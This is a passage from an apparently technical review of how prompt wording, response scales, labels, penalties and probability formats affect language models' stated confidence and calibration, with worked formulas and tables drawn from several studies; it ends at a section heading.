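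Neither wording was clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, while the two new wordings lowered Claude's from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909. But Claude had only eight wrong answers, so each one accounts for an eighth of its AUROC. A single wrong answer could produce the larger drop if its confidence rose above that of another 40% of the right answers.

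Some of Claude's shifts may also be ordinary variation between runs. Meyer and colleagues could not set its temperature, so it might have given different numbers even to the same question. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) measured this kind of variation by asking a Claude model to rate the same material repeatedly. The standard deviation for a question averaged 0.021 on a broad multi-subject test and 0.127 on a test of graduate-level science. If such ratings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, two of them will differ on average by:

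$$E|c_1 - c_2| = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,\sigma$$

That gives 0.024 on the first test and 0.143 on the second, and Claude's shifts of 0.053 and 0.066 lie between them. DeepSeek ran at temperature zero, so its shifts are better evidence that wording matters. An evaluator can find out whether wording matters for any model by asking it twice in the same words and comparing the difference between those results with the difference between wordings.

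Besides testing consistency, reversed framing can help measure and correct a bias toward high numbers. Suppose a model tends to write numbers that are too high by $b$, whatever they describe. If its underlying estimate is $p$, it will report $p + b$ for the chance of being right and $1 - p + b$ for the chance of being wrong. The two reports add up to $1 + 2b$, from which we can calculate $b$, and averaging the first with one minus the second gives $p$. For example, a model that reports 0.85 and 0.25 has a bias of 0.05 and an estimate of 0.80. This works only if the bias is the same for both questions. Meyer and colleagues published only the size of the shifts, so we can't tell from their results whether it was.

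### Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues put short remarks before eight classification tasks and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10. In some remarks, they told the model that its last answer was perfect or full of mistakes. Other remarks were irrelevant, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. In another version, they told the model to make its score reflect its internal probabilities. The table gives the averages for three open models, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

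| Added text | Average stated confidence | Correlation with token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to match internal probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

All three kinds of remark raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token confidence. The instruction had no significant effect on either.

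Irrelevant remarks at the start of the prompt raised confidence slightly more than criticism did, so most of the rise seems to come from having extra text there, whatever its tone. Praise added at most another 0.16 points on the ten-point scale. Criticism should have lowered confidence if the models had treated it as evidence of a poor record.

The weaker correlation with token confidence doesn't show that stated confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Token confidence doesn't measure correctness, and the researchers didn't report how well stated confidence separated the two. The remarks came before the answers, so they may have changed both the answers and the token confidence. The models are small, and the worked examples in the prompts suggest they were base versions, so the results may not apply to current chat models.

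Placing the remark after the answer would help to separate these possibilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models store information about confidence before they write the number, then retrieve it when they write it. In a standard language model, later text cannot change the internal activity at earlier words. A remark after the answer can therefore affect only how the model uses the stored information or what it computes afterwards, whereas a remark at the start can also affect the answer and the stored information. The paper did not test paraphrases or instructions to respond "uncertainly" or "confidently", so it is not known whether they alter the stored estimate or only the report.

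### Why the findings are compatible

Taken at face value, the published figures suggest anything from near-perfect stability to serious unreliability.

| Study and models | Change of wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kale: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Two almost identical requests | Correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 |
| Xia and colleagues: mostly open models of 7 to 123 billion parameters | Seven requests, including different ranges and verbal labels | Robustness of 0.913 |
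| Meyer and colleagues: DeepSeek Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase and reversed framing | Average shift of 0.043 to 0.084, with 4% to 9% of answers crossing 0.8 |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues: three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters | Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks | Average confidence up by 0.02 to 0.04 on a 0 to 1 scale, and a weaker correlation with token confidence |

The models, prompts and measures all differ, and the same scores can look stable on one measure and unstable on another. Suppose a model rates the same five answers under three wordings, and a system sends any answer rated below 0.8 to a human reviewer.

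| Answer | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| **Compared with wording 1** | | | |
| Correlation | | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Robustness | | 0.935 | 0.97 |
| Average shift | | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Decisions changed | | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The scores from wording 2 correlate almost perfectly with those from wording 1, because a uniform change in level does not affect correlation. But they are 0.13 lower on average, which sends answers B, C and D to the reviewer. Wording 2's robustness of 0.935 is better than the 0.913 that Xia and colleagues found, even though the change in wording reverses most of the decisions.

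Wording 3 has a lower correlation with wording 1 but changes no decisions. It reorders the top four answers, which would matter to someone who wanted to pick the best one. The correlation is still 0.90 because answer E scores far below the others under both wordings. A few very low scores can keep the correlation high even when the high scores differ considerably between wordings, and most of the scores that models give are high.

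Kale's correlations therefore don't rule out the shifts that Meyer and colleagues found. The tone results are a separate comparison, between stated confidence and token confidence under the same prompt. The confidence stated under two wordings could agree closely and still have little to do with token confidence.

The number of changed decisions also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6 in the example, only E would go to the reviewer under all three wordings. A shift matters most when many scores lie close to the threshold, so an evaluator should count changed decisions at the threshold the system will use.

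### Example scores

Evaluators often include a worked example to show the model how to format its reply, but the example also gives the model a number to imitate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues varied the example scores on three tasks, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When two examples had the same score, the models' own scores bunched together. When an example had a very high score, the models mostly reported scores of 8 to 10. Accuracy and correlation with token confidence tended to be highest when the two example scores were close but not identical.

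From this search, the researchers chose the middling scores in their base-model prompts and the single example score of 2 for instruction-trained models. These scores may not suit other evaluations. The researchers chose them using three of the eight tasks in the main study, so the prompts may look better there than they would on new tasks.

Across 363 combinations of model, task and prompt, stated scores that varied more correlated more strongly with token confidence but were further from it in value. If example scores widen the spread, they could therefore help a system rank answers while making the numbers worse as probabilities. An evaluator who needs an example only to show the format can use a placeholder, such as "Probability: [number from 0 to 1]".

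### Whether caution helps

An instruction to be cautious might make a model lower its confidence mainly in its wrong answers, which would improve discrimination. Or it might lower every number by about the same amount, which would leave the order of the answers, and so the AUROC, unchanged. The second effect can still improve the Brier score of an overconfident model. If average confidence is $\bar{c}$ and the share of right answers is $\bar{o}$, taking $\delta$ off every score changes the Brier score by:

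$$\Delta\text{Brier} = \delta^2 - 2\delta\,(\bar{c} - \bar{o})$$

Lowering every confidence score by the same amount improves the Brier score only if the reduction is less than twice the model's average overconfidence. If the model is underconfident, any such reduction makes the Brier score worse. When Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash in a second call how confident it was in its answers, its confidence averaged 0.776, although 90.9% of the answers were right. Subtracting 0.1 from every confidence score would have worsened its Brier score from 0.132 to about 0.17, assuming no confidence score fell below zero. A standard warning against overconfidence could worsen the Brier score in the same way.

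A stated penalty is a more precise way to ask for caution. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed telling models to answer only if they are more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ can then expect this score from answering:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

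This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. A target of 0.75 means a penalty of 3 points, and a target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues call it behavioral calibration when a model answers or declines in line with every such target. They proposed it as a test and left open whether existing models would pass.

The penalty should affect whether the model answers, but not its estimate of the chance that its answer is right. The chance that 897 is correct is the same whether an error loses 1 point or 100. Fleming and colleagues instead paid people under a scheme that rewarded accurate probabilities. When the only incentive is a penalty for wrong answers, reporting a more accurate probability can improve a model's score only if the model also uses that probability to decide whether to answer.

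In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. The models answered school mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The prompt described the model as a careful expert test-taker, gave the scoring rule, asked for an answer and a numeric confidence, and allowed the model to abstain.

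Stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, each model's average confidence at penalties of 10 or more was within 0.02 of its average over all penalties. Calibration and the researchers' measure of how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones also stayed about the same. A good reporter's confidence should be stable in this way, but the models also kept answering almost everything, even at penalties where their stated confidence implied that they should often abstain.

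Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference, which makes it less likely that they had misunderstood the scoring rule. All ten models date from 2025, so newer ones may respond differently, and two of the three tests used only 128 questions per penalty.

The size of the penalty may also matter less than other parts of the prompt. Zong and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, combined a request for confidence with announced payoffs and guidance on how to behave. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), they found that the reward for abstaining had far more influence on whether models answered than the penalty for errors did. A model that worked out the expected score would care about both. With a reward of $r$ for abstaining and a penalty of $\lambda$ for errors, it should answer only when:

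$$p > \frac{r + \lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

A penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, with no reward for abstaining, gives a confidence threshold of 0.75, and so does a penalty of 1 with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining. If models respond strongly to one change and weakly to the other, they are probably reacting to how the prompt describes the choice instead of calculating the threshold.

Training a model to follow stated targets has also proved difficult. Wu and colleagues put a different target in each training prompt and rewarded the model accordingly, but its decisions remained insensitive to the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues blamed noise from sampling targets across the full range. Mohamadi and colleagues found that a single model given the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it. Separate models, each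 trained for one penalty, did better at high penalties than a threshold applied from outside.

These experiments give better evidence about penalties than about plain requests for caution. In the closest test of an instruction about reporting, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues told small models to match their internal probabilities, which had no significant effect. To find out whether a cautious prompt is worth using, an evaluator can fix a set of graded answers, ask about each one with and without the instruction, and subtract the average drop in confidence from every score the plain prompt produced. If the cautious prompt does no better than these adjusted scores, the instruction has no benefit over subtracting a constant.

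## Choosing the response format: numbers, words or a decision to pass

After settling the wording, an evaluator still has to choose the form of the reply. For the answer 897, the model could express its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, a phrase such as "fairly confident", or a list of several possible answers with a probability for each. It could also choose between answering for points and passing. The number, the phrase and the list should agree once the evaluator converts them to one scale. The decision to pass also depends on the scoring rule, but it should follow from the same estimate.

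### Why so many replies are 90, 95 or 100

Models reporting their confidence on a 0–100 scale mostly use only a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for an answer and a whole-number confidence on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. The three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of each model's replies.

| Model | Commonest reply | Three commonest together | Different values used |
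|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42% of replies) | 85% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 92% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (36%) | 78% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (39%) | 82% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51%) | 89% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 90% | 15 |

The models' favorite numbers were also too high. GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the questions where it wrote 95, and Gemini on 79% of those where it wrote 100. In the two models whose token probabilities Dai and Wang examined, multiples of five received over 92% of the probability on the most likely tokens, so the preference exists before the model picks a token. Dai and Wang suspect that it comes from how often round numbers appear in training text, but they did not test this.

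When a model's confidence scores cluster on a few values, an operator has few places to set a threshold. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B judge whether 872 film-review sentences were positive or negative. The model used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its replies were exactly 95. When the least confident 23.6% of the sentences were set aside, the model was right on 97.9% of the rest. An operator who wanted 98% accuracy would have had to set aside 39.7%, because no threshold lay in between.

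Ties can also distort comparisons between methods. A common score is the area under a curve that shows accuracy on the remaining answers as the evaluator discards the least confident ones. When many answers share a confidence value, the curve has only a few real points, and researchers often join them with straight lines, even though no thresholds exist between them. Across four classification tasks, sampling agreement ranked first of five methods when straight lines were used, with an area of 0.808. When Merdjanovska and colleagues drew the curve in steps, the area fell to 0.683 and the method ranked last. Token confidence, which has almost no ties, scored 0.723 both ways.

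If the evaluator can see token probabilities, there is a cheap way to break the ties. Instead of taking "95" at face value, Merdjanovska and colleagues average over the digits the model might have written:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens digit}=d) \;+\; \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units digit}=d)$$

Suppose the model gives the tens digit a 0.8 probability of being 9 and 0.2 of being 8, and the units digit a 0.9 probability of being 5 and 0.1 of being 0. Its score is 88 + 4.5 = 92.5. On the film reviews, this method produced 630 different scores instead of eight, and the operator could reach 98% accuracy by setting aside 28.1% of the sentences. But average AUROC over the four tasks rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the method mostly provides more possible thresholds. Without token probabilities, an evaluator can average the numbers from four sampled replies, which did about as well but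 requires generating four replies instead of one.

### Testing the case for a 0–20 scale

A shorter scale might stop models from defaulting to 95. Dai and Wang repeated their experiment with five scales and added a seventh, smaller model, Llama 3 8B. All seven did best on a scale from 0 to 20, according to a measure based on meta-d′.

Meta-d′ comes from signal detection theory, which studies how well people tell two kinds of event apart, such as a tone and silence. A person's sensitivity is:

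$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of tones the person reports, the false-alarm rate is the share of silences they mistake for a tone, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Meta-d′ is the $d'$ an ideal observer would need to produce the person's confidence ratings, and researchers normally estimate it by fitting a model to the whole pattern of ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by $d'$. A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings reflect all the information behind the answers, and a lower ratio means some of that information was lost.

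The formula in Dai and Wang's paper is simpler. They rescale each reply to a value $\hat{c}$ between 0 and 1, count it as high confidence if it is above a cut-off $t$, and compare right answers with wrong ones:

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}\bigl(P(\hat{c}>t \mid \text{right})\bigr) - \Phi^{-1}\bigl(P(\hat{c}>t \mid \text{wrong})\bigr)$$

The paper gives the same expression for $d'$, but with a different cut-off. If the calculation followed these formulas, the M-ratio compares the confidence scores at one cut-off with the same scores at another, and gives little information about the model's skill at the task. Standard meta-d′ would not have fitted these tests easily either, because researchers typically use it for choices between two options, which is why *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* uses AUROC instead.

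The same cut-off also selects different replies on different scales. Dai and Wang name two cut-offs, 0.9 and 0.95, but give one figure for each scale and don't say which cut-off they used for it.

| Scale | Average M-ratio, seven models | Replies above 0.9 | Replies above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.70 | 5 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 0.77 | 10 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 0.82 | 19 and 20 | 20 |
| 0–50 | 0.77 | 46 to 50 | 48 to 50 |
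| 0–100 | 0.76 | 91 to 100 | 96 to 100 |

GPT-5.2's most common reply on the 0–100 scale is 95, so raising the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.95 moves 42% of its replies from high confidence to low. A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model writes 100 for 40% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, 95 for another 40% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and 80 for the rest. With a cut-off of 0.9, 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones count as high confidence, and the formula gives 0.59. Now suppose the model uses a 0–10 scale and writes 10, 9 and 8 for the same three groups. Only the 10s count as high confidence, so the shares are 40% and 10%, and the formula gives 1.03. The model ranks its answers identically on both scales, so its AUROC is 0.68 on each.

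This problem is milder for the comparison between the 0–20 and 0–100 scales, because 19 and 20 correspond to 95 and 100. It would still matter if models avoided 19 as an awkward number and wrote 18 or 20 instead.

ECE, which doesn't need a cut-off, was also lower on the 0–20 scale, but how much lower depends on how the answers are binned. On general-knowledge questions, with bins of equal width, the 0–20 scale cut GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.082 to 0.054 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.115 to 0.082. With equal numbers of answers in each bin, ECE fell by only 0.003 for each model, from 0.051 to 0.048 and from 0.078 to 0.075.

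AUROC for each scale would be the most useful evidence, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0–100 scale, and at least one of those figures conflicts with their other results. They report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, but Gemini wrote 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those, barely more than its overall accuracy of 78%. With so many right and wrong answers tied at 100, its AUROC could be no higher than about 0.6, even if it ranked all its other answers perfectly.

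The shorter scale did spread the replies out. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's replies were about as varied as seven equally common values on the 0–20 scale, compared with three on the 0–100 scale. The M-ratio advantage also held at three temperatures for GPT-5.2 and Maverick, and under two other prompts for GPT-5.2. But more varied numbers are not necessarily more informative. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared a 0–9 scale with 0–100. For Qwen3-32B, the area under the stepped curve was 0.716 on the 0–9 scale and 0.713 on the 0–100 scale. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the areas were 0.773 and 0.771. They didn't test 0–20, which is still worth trying. To compare 0–20 with 0–100 for a particular model, an evaluator can ask for confidence in the same graded answers on both scales and compare AUROC.

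### Moving the ends of the scale

Dai and Wang also raised the bottom of the scale while keeping the top at 100. The prompt always described the lowest number as no confidence and the highest as absolute certainty, so a model that was 50% confident should have written 80 on a scale from 60 to 100. Starting the scale at 20 made little difference, but starting it at 60 lowered every model's M-ratio, from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 for Qwen3-30B.

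The models mostly kept to the top few numbers whatever the scale, unlike the German television viewers described earlier, who adjusted their answers to fit the scale they were given. On the 60–100 scale, the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's replies covered 3.1% of the range, or little more than one point.

Converting the scores to a common scale may explain part of the fall in the M-ratio. A 95 on the 60–100 scale becomes (95 − 60)/40 = 0.875, so it no longer passes a cut-off of 0.9. If the model still used 95 for 95% confidence, the converted score understates its confidence. The narrow clustering is the firmer result because it doesn't depend on the cut-off.

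Unusual ranges weakened the preference for round numbers without removing it. On scales of 0–73, 14–86 and 7–79, the share of GPT-5.2's replies that were multiples of five fell from 94% to between 72% and 77%. On a scale of 3–38, where only seven of the 36 permitted values are multiples of five, they still made up 58% to 68% of replies, depending on the model. Between 8.6% (GPT-5.2) and 21.2% (Qwen3-30B) of replies fell clearly outside the 3–38 range, and M-ratios on this scale were between 0.40 and 0.72. Even replacing 100 with 97 as the top of the scale lowered the M-ratio of all six models by 0.02.

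An unusual range therefore doesn't make the model choose its number more carefully, and it adds invalid replies that the evaluator has to discard or interpret. A range whose numbers already mean something, such as percentages, avoids those invalid replies.

### Words in place of numbers

Verbal labels can help when a model gives nearly the same number for every answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, more than 98% of Gemma 4 31B's numeric replies on a hard multiple-choice test were 100, which made them useless for ranking answers. On the same test, its replies on a scale of ten labels varied enough to be useful. But across the four models that used both formats, neither format was reliably better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.53 to 0.65 for labels and 0.51 to 0.68 for numbers.

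Labels have to be converted to probabilities, and the conversion can make a model look better calibrated than it is. Ghosh and colleagues first gave each label the accuracy of the answers that carried it, so if 40% of the answers marked "fairly confident" were right, the label meant 0.4. They dropped this method as circular, because it makes any set of labels look well calibrated on the answers used to define it, and gave each label a fixed value instead. A conversion fitted to graded answers is fine as long as the evaluator tests it on different answers.

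Free hedging, as in "I believe it was 20", is harder to convert to a number because people disagree about what it means. Tao and colleagues note that either 30% or 70% would be a reasonable reading of "I believe the answer is apple". They collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences from crowdworkers and kept 12,762 after removing those far from the average of the most careful raters. They then trained a small model to predict the average rating. Its typical error was about 7 points out of 100, compared with 13 or 14 for GPT-5 on the same task. Discarding so many ratings makes the model look more accurate than it would be for ordinary readers.

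They also compared hedging with stated numbers on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions. The AUROC results depended heavily on the model.

| Model | AUROC, told to hedge when unsure | AUROC, asked for a number |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.56 | 0.73 |

Claude Sonnet 4's numerical confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, while its hedges were quite informative. GPT-5 showed nearly the opposite pattern. Some of these differences may reflect how often each model refused to answer, because the models gave new answers under each prompt and Tao and colleagues counted a refusal as zero confidence. Without the instruction to hedge, the AUROC based on wording fell to 0.62 for Claude and 0.50 for GPT-5. An evaluator therefore can't infer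 much from the tone of an ordinary reply, or assume that the format that works better for one model will work better for another.

A fixed list of labels, each with a stated probability range, is easier to interpret than free hedging because the evaluator has decided in advance which probabilities each label stands for. The list also makes the prompt longer, and the model may still choose a label by its wording and ignore the range.

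### Rating one answer or all of them

A respondent can report confidence in two stages, by picking an answer and then rating how confident they are in it, or in one stage, by spreading 100% over all the possible answers. *Elicitations of Confidence*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, compares the two in people. Across seven studies, the highest probability in a one-stage reply was on average higher than the confidence rating in a two-stage reply, especially on hard questions.

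In three of the four preregistered studies, the gap disappeared without the replies in which people reported less than 50% confidence in the answer they had picked. Such replies make no sense when there are only two options, because the other answer would then be more likely.

In models, the one-stage format had the opposite effect. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) tested three formats in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*: one answer with its confidence, two guesses with a probability for each, and a full probability distribution adding up to 1. The table gives average results on three multiple-choice tests, two of them medical.

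| Model and format | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one answer | 0.263 | 0.648 | 0.263 |
| GPT-4.1, two guesses | 0.178 | 0.734 | 0.197 |
| GPT-4.1, all options | 0.136 | 0.760 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3-4B, one answer | 0.425 | 0.658 | 0.426 |
| Qwen3-4B, two guesses | 0.393 | 0.655 | 0.392 |
| Qwen3-4B, all options | 0.202 | 0.670 | 0.247 |

DeepSeek-V3 and a larger Qwen3 model also did best with the full distribution. Accuracy hardly changed, so the format mainly lowered confidence. Although GPT-4.1 was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell from about 0.98 to 0.85. Some of people's two-stage reports had been too low to make sense, whereas the models' reports were nearly all too high.

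The format makes the model consider alternatives, and it also makes the numbers add up to 1. Wang, Ma and Liu separated the two by asking for a probability for every option without requiring a total. Qwen3-4B's ECE was then 0.391, not much better than the 0.425 for a single answer. When they divided the same ratings by their total, it fell to 0.145, which was lower than when the model did the balancing itself. For GPT-4.1, ECE was 0.223 without the requirement and 0.109 after the division. Most of the improvement in calibration on these tests therefore came from arithmetic that an evaluator can do afterwards. With a rating $s_i$ for each option, the rescaled probability is:

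$$P_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

When a model's probabilities do not add up to 1, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) divides each one by their total. If a model rates four options at 90%, 60%, 30% and 20%, the total is 200%, so the highest-rated option falls from 90% to 45%. This correction would also be a natural check on the ratings that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues collected separately for each option, which added up to as much as 315%.

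Rescaling works less well when the evaluator can't list the possible answers. For open questions, Wang, Ma and Liu added "None of the above" to hold the remaining probability. Dividing by the total still improved ECE, but it lowered AUROC for both models in this test, from 0.733 to 0.674 for GPT-4.1. The full distribution can also do worse than a single number. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), it gave Qwen3-4B a worse ECE and Brier score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. A model that hasn't solved such a problem can't easily identify plausible wrong answers, so it may have no sensible options to divide its probability among.

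### Answering or passing

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether models express the same confidence in numbers, labels and decisions. They gave five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, 500 questions from each of six sets, ranging from well-known facts to competition mathematics. In one format the model wrote a whole number from 0 to 100. In another it chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". In the third it could answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

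With this penalty, a model whose chance of being right is $p$ scores $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points on average by answering, so it should pass whenever $p$ is below two-thirds. A model that is really 90% sure would average 0.7 points by answering and should never pass.

Before the experiment, Ghosh and colleagues set 0.60 as the minimum rank correlation for treating two formats as measures of the same thing, and every pair fell well below it.

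| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

The numbers had a severe ceiling effect. Of 15,000 numeric replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation for measuring correlations. This can't fully explain the low correlations, because the one between labels and passing doesn't involve the numbers and was still far below 0.60. But the labels were also limited, since the untuned 7-billion-parameter model used almost only "certain" and "no idea".

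The ceiling also can't explain why the models contradicted themselves by passing on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or higher, or about 3,500 questions. The numbers were probably wrong, rather than the passes. On the 842 questions where Ghosh and colleagues could compare all their signals, only 28% of the answers were right, so a model with accurate confidence would have passed on most of them.

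Results on those 842 questions also show why good calibration isn't enough for this decision. Confidence from the labels had a lower ECE than sampling agreement but half the resolution. A classifier reading the model's internal activity had a resolution in between, at 0.052. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, the calibrated label confidence never rose above 0.50. Under the two-thirds rule, a system using it would have passed on every question in those nine, including those the model got right.

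Larger models behave more consistently. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* tested eight of them, including GPT-4o and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered, stated its confidence, and later chose whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. The near-zero correlations from Qwen2.5 are therefore a poor guide to larger models. But agreement between a model's stated confidence and its decision is also weak evidence that either is accurate. Overall, the models passed less often when the researchers removed a cautionary sentence from the prompt.

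A single decision to pass shows only whether a model's confidence is above or below the threshold. In principle, an evaluator could estimate the confidence more closely by varying the penalty. A model that answers when an error loses 3 points but passes when it loses 9 should have a confidence between 0.75 and 0.9. This method fails if the model ignores the penalty, as the ten models tested by Wang and colleagues largely did.

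Asking for a number and applying the threshold outside the model works better. When Wang and colleagues did this for Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 points or more, GPT-5 mini's average score, divided by one plus the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, the score they would have received for passing on every question. Their stated confidence was so inflated that the threshold let through too many wrong answers. The evaluator therefore has to correct the stated confidence against graded answers before using it to decide when the model should pass.

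## Asking for ranges instead of single probabilities

Some questions have a quantity as their answer, such as the date of an event, the cost of a project or the yearly risk of an accident. Asking for the probability that an exact figure is right makes little sense, because almost any exact figure will be slightly wrong. The evaluator can use a range instead, in one of three ways. In interval production, the evaluator sets the confidence level and the respondent supplies the range, as in "Give a range that you are 90% sure contains the cost." In interval evaluation, the evaluator supplies the range and the respondent gives the probability that it contains the true value. The third way is to ask for each end separately, first a figure the cost has only a 5% chance of falling below, then one it has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

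Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value, so a well-calibrated respondent's 90% ranges have a coverage of 90%. Overprecision means giving ranges that are too narrow for the stated confidence. Coverage alone is easy to game, since anyone can reach 90% by giving absurdly wide ranges nine times out of ten. The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For a range from $l$ to $u$, a true value $y$ and a confidence level of $1-\alpha$:

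$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,\max(l-y,\; y-u,\; 0)$$

Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, each unit by which the range misses the true value adds 20 points. If the true value is 75, a range of 40 to 70 scores 130 (30 for its width and 100 for missing by 5), and a range of 30 to 80 scores 50.

### Producing a range and judging one

When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the true value, typically only about half of the ranges do. Haran's *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates* takes this figure from Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999). But in two experiments published in 2004, overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged how likely the same ranges were to contain the true value.

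One explanation is that people judge from a small sample of remembered cases and assume that the sample shows the full spread. If someone remembers $n$ cases at random, the stretch from the lowest to the highest covers on average this share of all cases:

$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

A range from the lowest to the highest of three remembered cases covers 50% of all cases on average, and it takes 19 remembered cases to cover 90%. Someone evaluating a fixed range can instead count the share of remembered cases that fall inside it, which is right on average even in a small sample. But this advantage should disappear when people judge their own range using the same cases they used to produce it, because all of those cases fall inside the range.

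Haran describes a procedure by Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) in which people evaluate ranges of different widths until their confidence in one of them matches the target level. People were less overprecise with this procedure, but they became as overprecise as before when they went back to producing ranges.

### Separate bounds and probabilities for every interval

Asking about each end of the range separately may also help, because each question prompts people to look for different evidence. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) summarize the main findings in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*. Soll and Klayman (2004) compared a single request for an 80% range with separate requests for a lower and an upper bound, each with 90% confidence. The separate bounds also define an 80% range, with 10% left on either side, but people were less overconfident when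 they gave them. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) had different people give the lower and upper bounds, and the resulting ranges were wider than those from people who gave both.

Haran did not find this benefit in an experiment with 103 people. A single 90% range and separate 5% and 95% bounds both contained the true temperature 74% of the time. Haran's own method did better. In it, all possible values are divided into intervals, and people assign each interval a probability. The probabilities must total 100%. A computer then builds a 90% range by starting with the most likely interval and adding its neighbors.

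| What people estimated | Coverage of a single 90% range | Coverage with probabilities for every interval |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington in a month | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

The election experiment is the strongest of the three, with 334 people and 16 presidents. The 29% for Washington comes from just 24 people. Both weather experiments also covered only a few days, so one unusually warm or cold spell could have affected most of the answers.

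The method did not bring the midpoints of people's ranges closer to the truth, so the gain came mainly from wider ranges. In the election experiment the average range doubled, from 18 years to 36. Width also depended on how the evaluator divided the scale, just as the German television viewers' answers depended on the answer scales. People who saw twenty intervals gave some probability to 6.4 of them on average, compared with 4.2 for people who saw ten, but their total range was smaller because each interval was narrower.

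### The four-step question

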